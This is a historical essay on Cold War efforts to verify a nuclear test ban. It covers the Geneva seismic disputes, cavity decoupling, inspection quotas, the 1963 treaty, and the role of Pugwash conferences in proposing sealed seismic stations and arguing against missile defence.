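*M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

and the Soviet scientists preferred

*M* = 4.2 + (2/3) log *Y*

The logarithms are to base ten, and log *Y* is zero at one kiloton. At that yield the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet formula gives 4.20, a difference of 0.55. Earthquakes become roughly ten times more numerous with each unit drop in magnitude. If the Americans were right, a monitoring network would therefore have to pick out a one-kiloton explosion from about 3.5 times (10 to the power 0.55) as many earthquakes as the Soviet formula implied. The gap narrows as the yield rises, because the American line is steeper.

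| Yield | American magnitude | Soviet magnitude | Earthquakes at least as large, American formula compared with Soviet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kt | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.5 times as many |
| 5 kt | 4.35 | 4.67 | 2.1 times as many |
| 20 kt | 4.95 | 5.07 | 1.3 times as many |
| 45 kt | 5.30 | 5.30 | The same |

The two sides' estimates largely follow from these formulas. In 1958 the experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now raised that number to 25,000, and the Soviet scientists lowered it to 7,400. The ratio between the new figures is 3.4, almost exactly what the formulas predict. In their final report the Soviet scientists lowered their estimate to 3,000. The difference between the formulas cannot explain that drop, so they must have changed some other assumption.

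Both formulas rested on only five explosions in one kind of rock, and the Soviet scientists had left out data from the smaller ones, so their value at one kiloton was an extrapolation. Later measurements allow a rough check, although seismologists have since revised their magnitude scales. Richards and Zavales give a formula published in 1981 for the Nevada site, which puts a one-kiloton explosion at magnitude 3.92, almost halfway between the rival figures. They also report that about 7,500 earthquakes a year are of magnitude 4 or more by modern counts. By the same tenfold rule, about 9,000 a year would be at least as large as that explosion. The 1958 estimate of 10,000 was therefore about as good as any the experts produced when they reopened the question.

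At the test site that the Soviet Union later developed in eastern Kazakhstan, a one-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of about 4.45, higher than even the Soviet formula predicted. Only about 2,700 earthquakes a year would match it, close to the final Soviet figure. The Soviet scientists were therefore nearer the truth about their own territory, but they argued from Nevada evidence. They had no test data of their own, since Fedorov told the meeting that his country had never exploded a nuclear device underground.

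### Instruments and readings

The Soviet delegation also objected to the seismograph the Americans had used to record the Nevada tests. The Americans considered this instrument, designed by Hugo Benioff, the best available for the fast vibrations of a P-wave. Soviet scientists said that it distorted signals and did not meet the 1958 specification, so its records could not show how the agreed network would perform. Fisk answered that no existing seismograph, Soviet ones included, met the specification in full. Fedorov compared the American reading of the 1958 text to Bible exegesis and said that the section on seismic apparatus was perfectly clear.

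In the second week, the delegations discovered that the English and Russian texts gave different requirements for magnification and response, and that each side had understood them in a way that fitted its own instruments. The only American scientist at the 1958 conference who was fluent in Russian had left before the experts prepared the final texts.

The Americans then built a seismograph to the Soviet reading of the specification and set it up in Oklahoma beside an instrument like those used in Nevada. A small earthquake occurred within eight hours, and the Soviet version showed the direction of the first movement much less clearly than the other. One earthquake is a small sample, but this was the only time in the dispute that an experiment settled a point, and the result went against the Soviet delegation. Soviet scientists continued to call the Nevada data irrelevant because the instruments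 were not identical to those of 1958.

The dispute over which readings to use was less one-sided. Hundreds of kilometres down, the Earth has a layer that slows seismic waves and scatters them, so stations roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from an explosion receive a weak signal or none. Seismologists call this region the shadow zone. The Soviet seismologist Yuri Riznichenko refused to use readings taken between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, arguing that they would understate the magnitude. He also wanted to exclude two stations in southern California whose readings were far below the rest. His method gave Blanca an average magnitude of 5.1, and the American method gave 4.8.

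Riznichenko's case for excluding the distant stations rested on a real physical effect. Seismologists correct each reading for distance, and a correction that allows too little for the shadow zone gives too low a result. The California stations were much closer to the explosions, and his main reason for excluding them was that their readings were low. Discarding low readings while keeping high ones raises the average. John Tukey, the American team's mathematician, accused him of distorting the numbers. Romney insisted that seismology gave no reason to exclude the shadow zone and that the Americans had used all their data properly.

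The scientists could not agree on how to measure seismic magnitude. Charles Richter had defined his scale for local earthquakes only, and seismologists had extended it to distant events in ways that did not quite match. Riznichenko remarked, "not trying to be serious", that a seismologist biased toward low values would choose the local scale. Fewer than thirty of the American stations that recorded the Logan and Blanca tests had instruments calibrated well enough to give a magnitude.

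### Inspections and the limits of a technical answer

The last task was to write criteria for deciding which events inspectors should visit. The Soviet draft would have classed an event as an earthquake if it lay beneath a densely populated area, or deeper than anyone could drill. The Americans objected that population had nothing to do with seismology, and calculated that the Soviet criteria would have classed the nuclear tests Logan and Blanca as earthquakes. Their own draft left most recorded events open to inspection, because they did not trust any existing method to rule out an explosion when the signal was weak. Fedorov asked what kind of scientists they were if they could not solve such a problem, and Fisk replied that science "is not the servant of political expediency".

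Better seismology would not have closed this gap entirely. Strict criteria for flagging a suspicious event let some explosions pass as earthquakes, while loose criteria send foreign inspectors to many harmless places. Scientists can estimate the number of missed explosions and needless inspections, but a government has to choose the balance between them. According to Jacobson and Stein, many of the American scientists came to think that the number of inspections was essentially a political question, as Moscow had always maintained.

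The group could agree only on a short account of its proceedings with four annexes. One was a joint list of improvements to instruments and techniques, and the other three gave the separate Soviet, American and British conclusions. No government had yet made its position conditional on the research in the joint annex. The group also did not settle whether a cheat could muffle an explosion in a large cavern.

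Barth, who read the verbatim records, concludes that scientists' positions on the disputed points correlated completely with nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about the merits of a ban. He found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments or that the Americans were instructed to stress disagreement. In his view, the data were uncertain enough to allow both sides' readings.

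The political scientist Robert Gilpin was harsher in 1962, writing that the Soviet delegates had tried to discredit the American data "mainly through specious scientific arguments" and, when that failed, had turned to contrived technicalities. But Jacobson and Stein quote another passage in which he judged the American scientists just as political as the Russians.

Gilpin's charge fits the quarrel over the seismograph, where the Soviet scientists held to their position after an experiment went against it. It fits the dispute over magnitudes less well. The British scientists accepted most of the American conclusions but not those on magnitude and the number of equivalent earthquakes. Their government was eager for a ban, so they were not entirely neutral. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist on the American delegation, is a better witness. In April 1960 he told Congress that seismologists had good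 counts of small earthquakes only for California and New Zealand. He said the uncertainty in extending those counts to the Soviet Union was considerably larger than the whole change that the Nevada tests had produced, and that Americans had probably made too much of that change.

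## How much uncertainty governments would accept, 1959-1963

By 1960 both governments knew that seismologists could not promise to catch every underground test. To decide whether to sign a ban anyway, each had to judge whether verification was good enough to accept the remaining risk of undetected cheating, a standard diplomats later called adequate verification. Instruments could not settle that judgment, because it depended on what a rival would gain from a few small secret tests and how much a one-in-four chance of exposure would deter it. It also depended on whether an unrestrained arms race would be more dangerous than some cheating.

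In early 1963 officials in Washington had the same seismic data but disagreed about how many inspections a year they needed on Soviet territory. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, thought five would be enough. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, would reportedly have settled for six. The official offer was seven, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, thought that was too few, according to Jacobson and Stein.

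Officials differed mainly over how much small tests mattered. In 1962 a Pentagon panel under Paul Nitze estimated that the proposed network would detect explosions above about 1.5 to 3 kilotons in tuff, the volcanic rock of the Nevada site, and above 10 to 20 kilotons in alluvium, a loose sediment. Nitze concluded that the Soviet Union could still study most of the important principles of weapon design by testing below those limits. Officials who favoured a ban acknowledged the risk but argued that continuing the arms race was riskier.

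### The big hole

After the Conference of Experts, Edward Teller asked scientists at Livermore and the RAND Corporation to look for ways of defeating the network it had recommended. Their early ideas included a porous container like an eggshell and an expandable one like a lung. None seemed practical. Shortly before the President's Science Advisory Committee visited Livermore in January 1959, Albert Latter of RAND returned to the idea of exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, which Bethe had examined and dismissed at Geneva.

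A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes and permanently deforms the rock around it, which sends out a strong seismic wave. In a cavity, the hot gas fills the space before it pushes on the walls. If the cavity is big enough, the pressure stays so low that the rock springs back, and the wave is much weaker. The pressure depends on the energy released per unit of volume, so the cavity's volume has to grow in proportion to the yield.

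By Latter's figures, decoupling by a factor of 300 would make a ten-kiloton explosion register like one of about 33 tons. The cavity would be a sphere 110 metres across and 900 metres underground. A country trying to cheat would have to remove about 700,000 cubic metres of rock and hide the work.

Bethe wanted a ban, but he accepted the theory at once. In the Berkner panel's discussions he put the factor at 700. When he presented the theory at Geneva late in 1959, he recalled, "the Russians seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole". Richards and Zavales report that Soviet scientists eventually conceded the physics but said nobody had shown it would work in practice. British delegates described small TNT explosions in cavities that seemed to support the theory.

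The American public heard a milder version from the Berkner panel, which reported only that decoupling could reduce the signal "by a factor of ten or more". Richards and Zavales read this as a less pessimistic estimate than Latter's. Jacobson and Stein, who knew what Bethe and Latter had told the panel, call it grossly misleading, though they allow that the panel may have been cautious because nobody had tested the theory. Jacobson and Stein's reading is better, because "or more" could cover any larger number. The government also kept Latter's paper secret until October 1959 and did not release it until December. For most of that year, opponents of a ban who were worried about cavities had to base their public arguments on the Nevada earthquake figures, and supporters could not answer their real objection.

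| Estimate or test | Factor by which a cavity weakens the signal |
|---|---|
| Latter's calculation, 1959 | 300 |
| Bethe, in the Berkner panel, 1959 | 700 |
| Berkner panel's published findings, 1959 | 10 or more |
| Cowboy, chemical explosions in cavities, 1960 | Less than 300 |
| Romney's testimony to Congress, 1963 | 200 |
| Sterling, nuclear explosion in a cavity, 1966 | About 70 |

The nuclear test came too late for the negotiations. In October 1964 the United States exploded a 5.3-kiloton device, Salmon, in a salt dome in Mississippi. In December 1966 it exploded a 0.38-kiloton device, Sterling, in the cavity left by Salmon. Latter was right about the principle, but he had overestimated the effect about fourfold. Making a cavity also proved difficult. The original plan was to dig one for a 100-ton shot in a year for $3.2 million, but Richards and Zavales find that the project had spent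 more than that by 1965 without starting to dig. The engineers ended up using a cavity made by an explosion fourteen times as powerful as the one it muffled. A country trying to hide a test would have risked detection by making a cavity this way.

Earlier experiments might have narrowed the range while diplomats were still bargaining. Soviet scientists opposed American plans for cavity explosions when the two sides discussed joint research in May 1960, and Soviet diplomats then refused to allow them. Jacobson and Stein suspect that the Soviets did not want proof that controls could not cover some tests.

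A physicist who had chaired a White House panel on nuclear tests in space later wrote in Forum on Physics & Society that the theory was "undeniably correct". He thought the important question was how anyone could dig so large a cavity undetected and keep it from collapsing. He added that such schemes rested on an unstated assumption that the Soviet Union would do anything it was able to do. Experiments in salt could test the theory, but they could not test this assumption about Soviet behavior.

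### Romney's estimate

On 28 January 1959 Carl Romney told a Senate subcommittee that each year 700 to 3,000 earthquakes would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. The Conference of Experts had estimated 20 to 100. Richards and Zavales put his figure for the Soviet Union and China at 100 to 500, and Jacobson and Stein put it at 100 to 600. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number for those two countries was about zero.

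Romney's total combined several estimates, and each of these made monitoring look harder than it was:

| Quantity | Romney, 1959 | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, worldwide | About 20,000 | About 7,500 |
| Smallest magnitude a dense global network detects reliably | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5, with fewer stations |
| Yield of an explosion of magnitude 4.75 | About 19 kt | About 10 kt in Nevada, 2.5 kt at the main Soviet site |

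Correcting these would have shortened the list of suspicious events, but analysts would still have needed a better way to identify the rest than the direction of the first ground movement. Surface waves provided one. In 1963 a group of seismologists compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions and found that most of the earthquakes made surface waves five to ten times larger than the largest from explosions of similar size. Lynn Sykes and colleagues later showed that 90 percent of events of magnitude 4.5 or more could be recognised as earthquakes because they were deep or far out at sea. Comparing waves identified the remaining 10 percent.

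The Berkner panel, which included Bethe, estimated about 1,500 unidentified events a year worldwide. That was in the middle of Romney's range, which suggests his figures did not simply reflect the views of his employer, the Defense Department. The panel thought existing technology could reduce the number to 300. Everyone was working from poor data. American estimates of shallow Soviet earthquakes came from records for 1932 and 1936. When seismologists used better records in 1962, the estimate for earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 fell from 100 a year to about 40, and the estimate for those above magnitude 4 fell from 600 to 170.

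Some new evidence supported the pessimists. In December 1961 the United States exploded a three-kiloton device, Gnome, in salt in New Mexico. Its waves were stronger than expected, which helped monitoring. But analysts misplaced the explosion so badly that the real site lay outside the area the Soviet proposals would have opened to inspectors. They also calculated a depth of 130 kilometres, at which the Soviet rules would have classed the explosion as an earthquake. The actual depth was about 350 metres. In March 1962 American and British experts still saw no prospect of identifying an explosion "by seismic means alone", according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee* (1962).

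### Three inspections or seven

The first Western plan, in December 1958, was to inspect every unexplained event equivalent to five kilotons or more and a fifth of the smaller ones. By the Berkner panel's figures, that would have meant more than 1,500 inspections a year around the world. The Soviet Union wanted a veto over each inspection. A quota avoided both problems by giving each side a fixed number of inspections to use as it chose.

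In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75 and inspecting about 30 percent of the unidentified events above that level. It expected this to mean about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union. That July Soviet negotiators offered three a year. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, the United States followed later that month, and in November the Soviet Union withdrew its offer.

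By August 1962 American seismologists expected only 10 to 15 unidentified Soviet events a year above magnitude 4.75. The American standard of 1960 called for inspecting 30 percent of such events, or three to five a year, so the old Soviet offer was nearly enough. Washington had since abandoned the threshold and was proposing to ban all tests, which brought in smaller and more numerous events. That was a real reason to ask for more inspections, but the smaller events were also the hardest to detect.

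The number of unexplained events matters as much as the number of inspections. If one of *N* unexplained events in a year is a secret test, and inspectors visit *q* of the events at random, the chance that they visit the test is *q*/*N*. A government developing a weapon would probably want several tests, so the table also gives the chance of visiting at least one of three tests.

| Inspections a year | One test among 100 events | One test among 12 events | At least one of three tests among 100 events | At least one of three tests among 12 events |
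|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 25% | 9% | 62% |
| 7 | 7% | 58% | 20% | 95% |
| 20 | 20% | 100% | 49% | 100% |

Three inspections among 12 events give a better chance of visiting a single test than 20 inspections among 100 events. Better seismology could therefore increase confidence more than a long dispute over the inspection quota. American officials also expected satellites and spies to help inspectors choose where to go, which would improve their chances over random selection.

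But inspectors might visit the site of an explosion without finding proof of it. Scientists working on inspection methods told Congress in March 1963 that they could not estimate the probability that inspectors would identify an explosion. Nobody had held a field exercise. If inspectors found proof on half their visits, the 58 percent in the table would fall to 29. William Foster, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made a more practical argument for a larger quota. He said a government would have to save one or two inspections until the end of the year, so with a quota of three it could use only one for most of the year.

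A misunderstanding made the bargaining harder. On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering two or three inspections a year, believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had said two to four would be enough. Kennedy's reply, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), said that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* gives Dean's explanation that he had suggested eight to ten inspections, of which only two had to be in areas without earthquakes, and that he had no interpreter with him. This may be where the smaller number came from.

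Wiesner had also told Fedorov privately that if Moscow again accepted a small number of inspections, Washington could probably reduce its own number. Jacobson and Stein accept that Wiesner did not mean three. Khrushchev later told the American editor Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his Council of Ministers to offer three on the understanding that this would settle the matter, and he felt betrayed when it did not. In February 1963 the Americans went down to seven, but the two sides got no closer.

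The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed over the number of sealed automatic seismic stations on Soviet territory. The stations were an idea from an unofficial meeting of scientists. The Soviet Union had offered to accept three, and by the end of January 1963 the United States had said that it might accept as few as seven. Richards and Zavales report these numbers for the stations, Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, reports the same numbers for inspections, and both are right. The stations would record earthquakes and explosions, while inspectors would look for physical proof at the site. Kennedy objected that the three Soviet sites lay outside the most active earthquake zones, so they would help to detect events but do little to identify them. Khrushchev agreed to move two of the sites.

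The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963) contains a joint letter in which Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, called the difference over inspections "real and substantial" and the difference over stations "fairly narrow". They also raised an idea from neutral countries, a quota of inspections spread over several years. A press report of the time, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put the offer at 30 inspections over seven years, slightly more than four a year, but the letter itself contains no figure.

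### Access that reassures and exposes

The numbers reflected a problem that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use to explain why arms control is so rare. As Daley summarises their argument, a state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but that access can also reveal weaknesses the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. If one side needs more access than the other can safely allow, they will not agree, even if a limit would benefit both.

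Restrictions that made inspections safer for Moscow also made them less convincing in Washington. Khrushchev wanted inspectors to travel in Soviet aircraft with Soviet crews and screened windows, and to carry no cameras. The Western governments were willing to let the host country provide the aircraft and choose the route. They limited each inspection to 500 square kilometres and accepted that some defence installations could be off limits, provided there was a remedy if a government abused the exemption. In return, the rival power would lead each team and supply more than half of its specialists. The Joint Chiefs then objected that the area was too small and that the host should not control the transport.

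The United States also had secrets to protect. In 1960, the Soviet Union demanded safeguards on American nuclear explosions for seismic research. In response, Washington offered to use devices from a shared pool of outdated bombs, which all three nuclear powers could examine internally. This would have shown the Soviet Union designs that the United States kept from most of its allies. Soviet negotiators refused to contribute any bombs, and the United States would not open its own to inspection unless they did.

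Fear of spying explains why Moscow disliked inspections, but it does not easily explain why Moscow would accept three but not seven. The rules for each visit would have been the same, and Khrushchev had already accepted inspections in principle. His own explanation was that he could not ask his colleagues for another concession, because opponents at home and in China would say that the West answered every concession by asking for one more.

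### The 1963 treaty and the Senate

In June 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections. On 2 July he announced that he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and for the first time he did not insist on a halt to underground tests as well. Britain and the United States had drafted such a treaty the previous August. Kennedy's negotiators still tried for a complete ban when talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. They had brought the seismologist Frank Press, but were told that the Soviet seismologists were all out of town or busy. After a few days they gave up on a complete ban, and the three governments initialled the partial treaty on 25 July. Its text does not mention monitoring. The Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

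Richards and Zavales argue that advisers underrated seismology and that this helped prevent a complete ban. They estimate that the network proposed in 1958 would have monitored events down to magnitude 3, about ten times better than the United States was asking for in 1963. Their case is strongest for the spring of 1960. The Soviet Union had accepted the American threshold of magnitude 4.75 in March, and with the methods of a decade later, few events above it would have needed inspecting. But the two sides still disagreed about the inspection quota and a halt to smaller tests, and in May the Paris summit collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Better seismic estimates would have removed one of several obstacles. Documents collected by the National Security Archive show that world opinion, pressure from allies, Soviet weapons work and the spread of nuclear weapons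 also shaped the American position.

By 1963 the main obstacle in Washington was the Senate. In May Senator Joseph Clark's staff counted at most 57 votes for a complete ban with seven inspections, ten short of the two-thirds needed. A ban with three inspections would presumably have won fewer votes. Wiesner later wondered whether the Senate would have accepted a complete ban with any number of inspections.

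The scientists may still be partly to blame for the shortfall in Clark's count. Senators had heard Romney testify in March that a cavity could weaken a signal 200-fold and that even an ordinary test of up to 20 kilotons might escape detection in alluvium. Better evidence might have won some of them over. Clark also made his count before Kennedy had a signed treaty to campaign for. But the Joint Chiefs objected to the ban itself as well as to the monitoring. They wanted any treaty to permit tests too small to detect, because if such tests were banned, the United States would stop them while the Soviet Union might not. They supported even the partial treaty only on conditions, including an extensive programme of underground testing, which Kennedy promised.

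## Pugwash and unofficial talks between scientists

Three American and three Soviet scientists came up with the idea for the sealed seismic stations that Kennedy and Khrushchev bargained over in early 1963. They proposed it in September 1962 at the tenth Pugwash conference, in London. The Pugwash conferences were the best known of the Cold War's unofficial channels.

In an unofficial channel, people from rival states talk without formally representing their governments, but they can reach those governments afterwards. Scholars now call such talks track two diplomacy, track one being the official kind. Diplomats carry instructions and can commit a state, so they have to be careful about what they suggest. Pugwash participants could not commit anyone, so they could easily try out an idea and drop it. Unlike lobbying, the talks required people from both sides. They also differed from scientific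 meetings, where researchers present findings they intend to publish, because the physicists at Pugwash talked largely about policy and mostly in private. Rotblat, the organisation's secretary general, described it in 1967 as a channel "through which ideas could be ventilated before they were taken up officially" (quoted from his papers in Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, 2018).

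The seismologists who met at Geneva in 1959 had official instructions, and they split along national lines on the disputed points. Scientists might do better at unofficial talks if they really came without instructions.

### How the conferences worked

In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, and radioactive fallout fell on a Japanese fishing boat. The physicist Joseph Rotblat deduced from measurements of the fallout that the bomb had a third stage, which produced most of the radioactivity and which the American authorities were trying to conceal. He told the philosopher Bertrand Russell. In July 1955 Russell, Rotblat and nine others, including Albert Einstein, issued a manifesto that warned of the danger of nuclear war and called on scientists to meet to discuss how to avert it.

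Russell first planned to hold the conference in New Delhi, but cancelled it after the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising of 1956. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met instead at Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. Rotblat thought they would more likely than not break up in disagreement, but they agreed on most of the agenda. They set up a committee of three British members, one American and one Soviet to organise more meetings.

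The committee argued for two days that December about what kind of meeting to hold. Rabinowitch, a biophysicist who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wanted meetings where scientists would clarify their own thinking about the social effects of their work. Leo Szilard, a physicist who attended but was not on the committee, wanted small meetings on immediate political problems, aimed at governments. The committee chose to alternate between the two. It rarely held large public meetings, though nearly 10,000 people came to one in Vienna in 1958.

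Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, describe how closely the committee controlled the conferences. People could attend only if the committee invited them, often on a personal recommendation, and an invitation one year did not guarantee another. Participants received the papers in advance, and afterwards they could not attribute anything to a named speaker. The organisers set aside small rooms for private conversations and filled the evenings with concerts, picnics and cocktail parties. At the end they published a general statement and sent it to heads of government.

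The rules also served to discipline participants. By the early 1960s the committee considered Russell, Szilard and the chemist Linus Pauling troublesome, each for a different reason, and all three became less involved.

National groups did much of the work between conferences. There were ten by 1962 and about thirty a decade later. Each followed nuclear policy at home, reported to the committee every year and paid it a contribution. Soviet members such as Topchiev belonged to the scientific elite and had direct links to the Kremlin, while officials in London and Washington distrusted Rotblat and Rabinowitch, who relied on better-connected colleagues.

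Western governments became more interested in Pugwash after a 1960 conference in Moscow. People close to them began to attend, including Wiesner, Henry Kissinger (then a Harvard academic who advised the US government) and Solly Zuckerman, a British government scientist. Rotblat recalls that these governments then tried to use Pugwash for their own purposes, as the Soviet government had done earlier.

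### Cyrus Eaton's money

Pugwash had little money of its own. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton, who was born in the village of Pugwash and owned the lodge where the first conference met, paid for that conference, the second and the fifth. Eaton also gave $10,000 of the $24,000 that American participants raised to travel to the third, in Austria (Sachse 2020, *Patronage Impossible*).

Eaton's office may have been as useful as his money. At the second conference, his assistant Betty Royon and her helpers worked nights, processing nearly 1,000 pages so that everyone had a record of each day's discussion by morning. In 1958 her staff sent a questionnaire to 35,000 scientists. The organisers did without Eaton's office at the summer 1959 conference in Baden, Austria, and Rotblat thought poor organisation had probably made that conference less effective.

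Eaton was also an embarrassment. In frequent interviews he praised the Soviet Union and attacked American foreign policy, and he let journalists describe the scientists' conferences as his own. In May 1960, after the Paris summit collapsed, Khrushchev kept his plane waiting at Orly airport to talk to Eaton and his wife in front of the press. That summer Eaton accepted the Lenin Peace Prize. In September a news agency quoted him as saying that "his" scientists would meet next in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists.

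Rabinowitch and the other two American committee members replied in a public letter that Eaton had not initiated the conferences, had no say in their content, could no longer pay for any, and could attend only as a guest. Royon also lost her role. In the 1960s the science academy of each host country usually paid for the conference. Pugwash therefore no longer relied on a donor who spoke to the press, but the national academies, which also dealt with governments on Pugwash matters, gained a larger role.

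The scientists then played down Eaton's role. He had been inviting scholars and public figures to the lodge to discuss world affairs since 1955 and saw the 1957 conference as one of a series, but the scientists dated Pugwash from their own first meeting. Sachse found that Rotblat's history of the 1958 conference mentions Eaton as a generous guest but omits the speech he gave at the end. She also found that the official list of participants omits Royon but includes some other staff. American participants had good reason to keep their distance, since a US Senate committee published a hostile staff report on Pugwash in 1961. Still, for decades much of what people believed about Pugwash came from insiders who had already shaped part of the record to protect its reputation.

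### Sealed stations, 1962-1963

Pugwash held two very different conferences in England in 1962. In *Pugwash 1962*, the physicist Dyson (1962) describes the August conference in Cambridge as small and informal, with disarmament as its only subject. It had about 50 participants, according to *Notes on COSWA IX and X* (1963), private notes by someone who followed both conferences. (Some members preferred the name COSWA, for Conferences on Science and World Affairs.) The London conference a few days later had 175 delegates and a general programme, but a few specialists could still work on one problem because Pugwash had made working groups a regular feature the year before.

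The six scientists proposed placing automatic recorders in earthquake zones and sealing them so that the host country could not alter the data. Journalists called them "black boxes". The idea could ease the Soviet fear of spying, because each box would record only ground movement, and outsiders would need to visit only one agreed place to service it or collect the records.

Soviet negotiators took up the idea within weeks, and by December they were offering three boxes on Soviet territory, with access for international personnel. In the British government's reply, recorded in Hansard as *HC Deb 19 December 1962 vol 669 c183W* (1962), a minister told the House of Commons that such stations could help detect events and, in the right places, help to some degree to identify them. But they could not identify every event, so they could not replace on-site inspection.

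American officials also took the boxes seriously. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records a meeting in early 1963, little more than four months after the London conference. The Soviet side handed over a list of its 73 permanent seismic stations and agreed to send data from some or all of them to an international centre. Foster, who led the American side, read out suggestions for automatic stations inside the United States.

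In March 1963 the Federation of American Scientists explained that the Soviet Union saw the boxes as a way out of the deadlock over inspections, while the United States saw them as an addition to inspections and to each side's own instruments. The Americans and the British were right that three boxes, or the seven that Washington wanted, could not have replaced visits to suspicious sites, even with data from stations outside the Soviet Union. At the 170-kilometre spacing that the Berkner panel had recommended for unmanned stations in 1959, each box would cover about 29,000 square kilometres, so three would cover an area slightly smaller than Portugal.

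American officials had known about unmanned stations for more than three years through the Berkner panel's recommendation, so they did not get the idea from the Pugwash conference in London. But Moscow was suspicious of American plans to put instruments on Soviet soil, and a proposal with three Soviet authors was probably easier for it to accept than the same proposal from the Pentagon.

Another possible explanation for the speed is that Moscow was already considering automatic stations and used the conference to find out how Americans would react. Officials briefed Soviet scientists before they attended. Pugwash would then have passed on a government's idea instead of supplying one, but it would still have been useful, because a suggestion by three physicists is easier to withdraw than an official offer.

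Either way, the idea did not change the outcome, because the 1963 treaty did not need seismic stations. The boxes may even have harmed the negotiations if they encouraged Khrushchev to think three inspections would be enough.

### The case against missile defence

By the early 1960s both superpowers were developing missiles to shoot down incoming warheads. Many people, including most Soviet officials, saw nothing wrong with a weapon that protected cities. From 1964 American scientists argued at Pugwash and related meetings that such defences would make nuclear war more likely, and that the two sides should limit them by treaty.

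Part of their case was that missile defences would drive an arms race. Suppose a government believes it can deter an attack only if 100 of its warheads would reach their targets. If the other side's defence stops a share *p* of them, the government must launch 100/(1 − *p*), which is 200 warheads if the defence stops half and 500 if it stops 80 percent. Extra warheads and decoys were cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop them, so the government would build them, and the other side would have spent a great deal of money without becoming safer.

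The other part was about who shoots first. In a simple example, each side has 1,000 warheads and one side also has 150 interceptors, each able to stop one warhead. If the rival fires all its warheads, the interceptors stop 15 percent, which would not save the country. But if the side with interceptors strikes first and destroys 800 of the rival's warheads, only 200 are left to retaliate, and the interceptors stop three quarters of them. A weak defence therefore helps a country more when it strikes first than when it is attacked. In a crisis, the rival would know this and have a reason to fire before it lost its missiles.

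Soviet participants did not at first accept that each side should keep the ability to retaliate. In *Article Review Forum No. 852*, a set of reviews of recent work on Pugwash, Matthew Evangelista writes that the Americans had to work hard to persuade them (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019). American accounts credit Lev Artsimovich, who led Soviet fusion research, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, with helping to persuade their government.

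Much of the persuasion happened in a smaller group that grew out of Pugwash, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study group. Its American chairman was Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who had attended the first conference in 1957. Garwin, who travelled to Moscow with the group, recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that its meeting places included the Presidium of the Soviet Academy. Changing anyone's mind took years, so regular meetings of a small group suited the subject better than an annual conference of 200 people.

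In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each side two defence sites with no more than 100 interceptors at each. Evangelista had access to Soviet archives in the 1990s, including those of the Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. His evidence is the best available, and he concludes that Pugwash affected Soviet policy. He found particularly valuable a report that Millionshchikov drafted for the Academy in September 1972 to justify continued state support for Pugwash. Millionshchikov knew what had happened, but because he was asking for money, he had a strong reason to claim credit.

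Other things also pushed the Soviet government towards a treaty. In June 1967 McNamara made the same case directly to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, so the argument reached the Soviet leadership without Pugwash, but Kosygin rejected it. Two years later the US Senate narrowly approved an American defence system, which the Soviet government wanted to stop. The Soviet Union's own system around Moscow was limited and expensive. The Soviet government therefore had good reasons to negotiate even without contact between Soviet and American scientists.

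The talks most likely affected what the Soviet side was ready to propose. When official negotiations began in 1969, several influential Soviet scientists had spent five years considering the argument that missile defences could be dangerous, and they could explain it to officials in Russian without an American in the room. Without the talks, there would probably still have been some limit on missile defence, but it might have come later or been looser.

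### How free the delegates were

Both ideas depended on Soviet scientists who could take them to their government, and critics have long questioned whether such people were independent. There is strong evidence that communist governments controlled their delegations. Kraft and Sachse report that officials in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and China chose participants for their political reliability, briefed them beforehand and questioned them on their return. In 1971 the political scientist Lawrence Scheinman doubted that an organisation with such delegations always counted as non-governmental.

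The historian Gordon Barrett argues that China used Pugwash to hide its nuclear ambitions and improve its image abroad. China stopped taking part in 1964, the year of its first nuclear test. John Krige, one of the 2019 reviewers, thinks Barrett is too harsh, because other countries also used Pugwash to pursue national aims and Barrett offers no evidence that the other delegates were fooled.

Krige doubts that the Western delegates were much freer. Wiesner needed no instructions because his views were already close to those of the White House. The West German government counted on the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker to defend its interests. In the early 1960s the State Department barred some advisers to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from meeting Soviet scientists separately under Pugwash auspices.

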